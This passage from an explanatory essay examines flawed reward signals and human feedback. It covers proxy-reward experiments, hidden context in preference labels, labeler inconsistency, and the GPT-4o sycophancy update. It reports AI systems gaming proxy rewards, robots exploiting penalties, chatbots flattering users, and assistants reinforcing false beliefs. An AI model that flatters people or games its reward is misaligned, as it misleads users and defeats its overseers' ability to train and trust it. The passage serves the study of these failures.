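| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
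| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

Every system ended up worse than where it started when trained without a penalty, but improved with the best one. In the traffic and blood sugar tasks, the best penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about 21%. The pandemic proxy leaves out political cost entirely. Staying close to the starting policy prevents a disaster there, but it gives the system no information about what the reward omits.

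The usual penalty for chatbots compares the probabilities of single actions, and it failed to improve on the starting policy in the pandemic and blood sugar tasks. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many hours it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The penalties that worked better compared how often the system reached each situation.

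Each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Developers can't observe the true reward, so these results are the best that a penalty can do. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing their robots for leaving familiar situations, and the robots did even worse because they learned to exploit the penalty.

The blood sugar task also shows that whether a reward counts as faulty depends on which reward the researchers call true. Pan and colleagues used the patient's costs as the true reward and treated a reward based only on health as faulty. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used health as the true reward, and their faulty reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin.

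### Whose preferences count

A reward model can also leave out who is doing the judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. One of its examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from rich families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.

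Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grants, and 20% gain 20 points. Including the information is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points per user on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor the answer without it, so the reward model scores it lower and the chatbot learns to leave it out. This happens even though every user answered honestly and correctly, because the comparisons record which answer each user preferred but not by how much.

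With more than two options, the results can be stranger. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair of options is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against the others. Suppose there are three possible answers and two groups of users.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
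| Utility for 60% of users | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of users | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of votes against the other two | 60%, 60% | 40%, 100% | 40%, 0% |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Answer A has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The reward model still gives B the highest score, because B wins every comparison with C. Without C in the comparisons, A would have scored highest. Changing which answers people compare can therefore change which one the system learns to give, even though the people and their preferences stay the same.

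The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the larger group claimed to like C better than B, the Borda counts would become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and the group would get its favorite.

Pooling is harmless if the hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every option, because the reward model then ranks the options by average utility. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but real disagreements between groups do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

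They also tested a case where the hidden context was which question labelers were answering. In a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, some labelers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each set of choices and on both together. They then checked how often the models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

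| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious use of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row learns a distribution of possible scores for each answer, so it can represent disagreement among labelers. The researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution, which penalizes answers that some labelers would strongly reject. This nearly halved the preference for harmful answers and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The labels were the same, with no record of which question each labeler had answered.

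## What human labelers and deployed assistants show

In nearly all the experiments on networks and reward models, researchers created the errors themselves. Studies of real experts and labelers have also found large errors, many of them systematic.

### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

One way to test how well people judge probabilities is to ask for a range with a 90% chance of containing an unknown number, then count how often it does. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) report in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that 90% ranges contain the truth as little as half the time. Professional economic forecasters show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the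 COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modelers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public. In April 2020, they asked both groups for 75% ranges on four questions about the pandemic by the end of that year.

| Who | Stated confidence | How often right | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in general, at the low end | 90% | 50% | 9 |
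| British experts, number of UK deaths | 75% | 36% | 5.3 |
| British experts, UK fatality rate | 75% | 57% | 2.2 |
| British public, number of UK deaths | 75% | 10% | 28 |
| Economic forecasters | 53% | 23% | 3.8 |

The last column divides the stated odds by the actual odds. Hepar II and similar networks began to lose correct diagnoses when errors in their probabilities exceeded a factor of about 1.6, so these errors look large enough to matter. The comparison is loose, though, because these people gave ranges for quantities, while a network's experts give probabilities for its tables. Mandelkern also points out in a co-written essay that people give ranges of about the same width whether they are asked for 50%, 90% or 99% confidence, so a range may be a poor measure of how sure somebody is. Soll and colleagues cite evidence that people do better when they assign probabilities to ranges set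 by somebody else.

This overconfidence is systematic, since nearly everyone's ranges are too narrow, and expertise doesn't reliably cure it. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found information technology professionals and students about equally overconfident. The professionals' ranges were centered closer to the truth, so they must also have been narrower. Soll and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. People had a fairly good idea of how much, say, commuting times in a city vary. They also knew they might be wrong about the typical commute, but they didn't know how to express this and didn't widen their distributions enough to allow for it.

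The middle of the range is also biased on some questions. The economic forecasters showed little optimism or pessimism overall, but the median British expert predicted 30,000 COVID-19 deaths in the UK when the official count reached 75,346. Averaging more such experts would not have helped much. The artificial overconfidence in the Hepar II experiments only exaggerated the probability of whatever was already most likely, which is a milder error than confidently predicting less than half the true figure.

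Some experts are also persistently worse than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analyzed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields whose answers were known. About three quarters of the experts failed a standard test of calibration. To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each study's panel 1,000 times to create panels of imaginary experts. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

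It is much harder to tell whether a particular expert is reliable. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, show that the usual 10 to 20 test questions are far too few. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten ranges, each with a 90% chance of containing the true answer, the chance that exactly nine of them do is only 39%.

### Labelers who contradict themselves

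Preference labels often have no known correct answer, but researchers can check whether a person gives the same label twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

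Suppose each person has a stable preference but picks the wrong side with probability ε each time, independently. The two choices then agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε²

An agreement of 68% implies an error rate ε of 20%. The rate is about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. If the errors were random, these rates would fall in the range where artificial label flips did fairly little harm to language models. However, ten people are a small sample, and the calculation misses errors that a person repeats, such as always picking the longer answer, because it counts them as agreement.

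Two people with the same preferences and 20% random error would also agree 68% of the time. In Wu's study, participants agreed with the original labels only 56% of the time. The two figures come from different data, so they are only weak evidence that people have different preferences in addition to making mistakes.

People also use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares scores and pairwise choices from expert judges of aesthetics. The judges' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and one judge gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Such differences are systematic errors by individual judges. Pairwise choices remove most of them, since a generous judge is generous to both items. The judges' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71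 to 0.87 when they gave scores.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictions in two public datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In one of them, PRISM, people's scores for two very similar exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The other dataset, PluriHarms, asks how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 29% of people's pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. (The paper's overall figure of 36% includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful.)

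Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers don't express a preference. Sometimes people have no opinion, for example about a greeting, but have to give a number. In other cases, they form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. Among 44 cases in PRISM where somebody gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, the researchers classified 57% as having no opinion and 32% as forming one on the spot.

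In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

This is good evidence that inconsistency matters, but not that the inconsistent raters are wrong. The scale itself may also explain part of the link. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. And because random answers average about 50 on this scale, careless raters can pull down the average for a prompt that most people consider very harmful, even if their errors have no consistent direction.

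### What labelers lean toward

Some errors are systematic because they come from a feature of answers that people like or trust. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested the effect of tone by varying how assertive answers were. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of which answers contained errors. They gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences. The researchers also saw early signs that training on such preferences makes language models more assertive.

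The preference for longer answers is only partly an error, since people often want the extra detail.

People also like answers that agree with them. A chatbot that flatters its users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy is called sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When an online community had decided that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

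Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, a modest but systematic difference.

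### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a developer trains on approval. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and users quickly complained that the model was absurdly flattering. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the weights of these signals shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they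 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights of the training signals can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal and two points lower on approval. If approval has 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If approval has 40%, the candid answer trails by 0.2, and training pushes the model toward flattery in every similar conversation.

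The checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the small share of users who tried it in a trial liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that users in the trial were also more likely to return to the new version daily.

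Afterward, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned to base training more on long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can test it. Several things changed at once, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal. Some evidence also suggests that the new signal was not the whole cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version that OpenAI restored was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Neither account mentions this, and the second describes the restored version as having "more balanced responses". Companies choose what to disclose about their failures and have little reason to write up an update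 that added a similar signal and went well, so published failures can't show how often approval signals do harm.

### Was the approval wrong, or its use?

With about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, random clicks largely average out, so the error was almost certainly systematic. It is less clear whether users judged wrongly or OpenAI misinterpreted their judgments.

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, gets praise for it, and clicks thumbs-up. If she clicked to report that she enjoyed the answer, the click is accurate, and the developer's mistake was to treat enjoyment as benefit. That is a structural error, because the behavioral model linking her clicks to her interests is wrong, and more careful clicking would not correct it. But if she wanted to know whether the plan was any good, believed she had found out, and would take the click back if she learned the truth, then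 the click is a mistake by her own standards. The error is then in the elicited judgment, and a later or better-informed rating could correct it.

The best test would be to ask the same users again once they had learned how good the advice was. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a test, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence suggests that the approval was real. Users in the trial came back more often, so they didn't just click thumbs-up because they were briefly flattered. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. They were still asking for warmth months after the flattery had become news. The complaints in April suggest that the approval wasn't real, but they may have come from different people than those who clicked thumbs-up.

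Cheng and colleagues' experiment fits both explanations. Participants may have reported accurately how satisfying the conversation was. The reward would then be missing a variable, because part of the harm would fall on the person they had quarreled with, who gives no ratings. But participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, which looks like a mistake by their own standards if they wanted sound advice. Each participant used only one version, so those given the sycophantic one had no candid answer to compare it with.

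The most direct evidence comes from a later study of another company's assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at Anthropic, used software to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with at least a moderate risk got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

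Sharma and colleagues also found signs of what happened next in two groups of about 50 cases each.

| What users did | What they said afterward |
|---|---|
| Sent personal messages that Claude had written or coached | Many regretted it at once, for example "it wasn't me" |
| Came to believe conspiracy theories or other false ideas, and often acted on them | Most still believed them |

The first group misjudged Claude's help by their own standards and soon realized it, so ratings collected a day later would have revealed many of their mistakes. The second group never found out they were wrong, so later ratings would have missed their errors, and their approval would always look accurate to a developer who counts only what users say. Both explanations therefore seem to be true of some users, and OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction would help only with the errors that people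 eventually notice.

This study could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the study had no comparison group that used a different assistant or no assistant. Risky conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the users' trust had changed.

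### Better judgments or better structure?

Developers work on both human judgments and model structure. OpenAI's reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, and whether it follows the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. Choosing these signals is mostly work on structure, and setting their weights is work on parameters. The expert testers are there to supply better judgments. OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts how it divides its effort between judgments and structure, or how much either kind of work has improved its models.

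Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often train on artificial examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role. They also tested a reward model that its developers had explicitly trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It still sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that carried more risk of distorting the user's beliefs or choices, which shows that stating a better goal doesn't guarantee that the reward model learns it.

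Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers are wrong to refine the algorithms that process labels before checking whether the labels express preferences. They recommend testing this by repeating some questions and rewording others. They admit that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labelers produces a better reward model.

None of this evidence compares the two kinds of work on the same system and budget. The closest measured comparison comes from expert forecasts, where researchers can keep the experts' answers fixed and change only the method of combining them. Cooke and colleagues compared three methods.

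| How the researchers combined the answers | Typical error, relative to the best method |
|---|---|
| Average of each expert's middle estimate | 1.65 |
| Middle of the experts' pooled distributions, equal weights | 1.13 |
| Middle of the pooled distributions, more weight on experts who did well on test questions | 1 |

Most of the gain came from using each expert's whole distribution instead of a single best guess. In one survey, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, while the pooled distributions gave a figure close to the true number, 200. Weighting the experts by performance helped less with such point estimates than with the quality of the stated uncertainty. On that measure, it beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, even on questions not used to set the weights.

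Training experts may help less than weighting their answers by performance. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study in three African countries, every expert failed the calibration test despite training sessions, but the performance-weighted combination of their answers passed in all three countries. A better way of combining judgments can therefore succeed even when each separate judgment fails. The study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that training is useless, and many experts in an earlier American study that met in person were well calibrated.

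Developers could weight their labelers in the same way, but only where they have questions with known answers, which are much harder to write about tact or acceptable risk than about facts. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for language models, points out that even unanimous labelers may be mistaken. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares checking labelers against an expert's labels with checking them against their own labels on repeated items. The second method worked better over a wide range of conditions, especially when the two answers in a pair were close in quality. It is a good test of whether labelers are careful, but a labeler who consistently prefers flattering answers would still pass.
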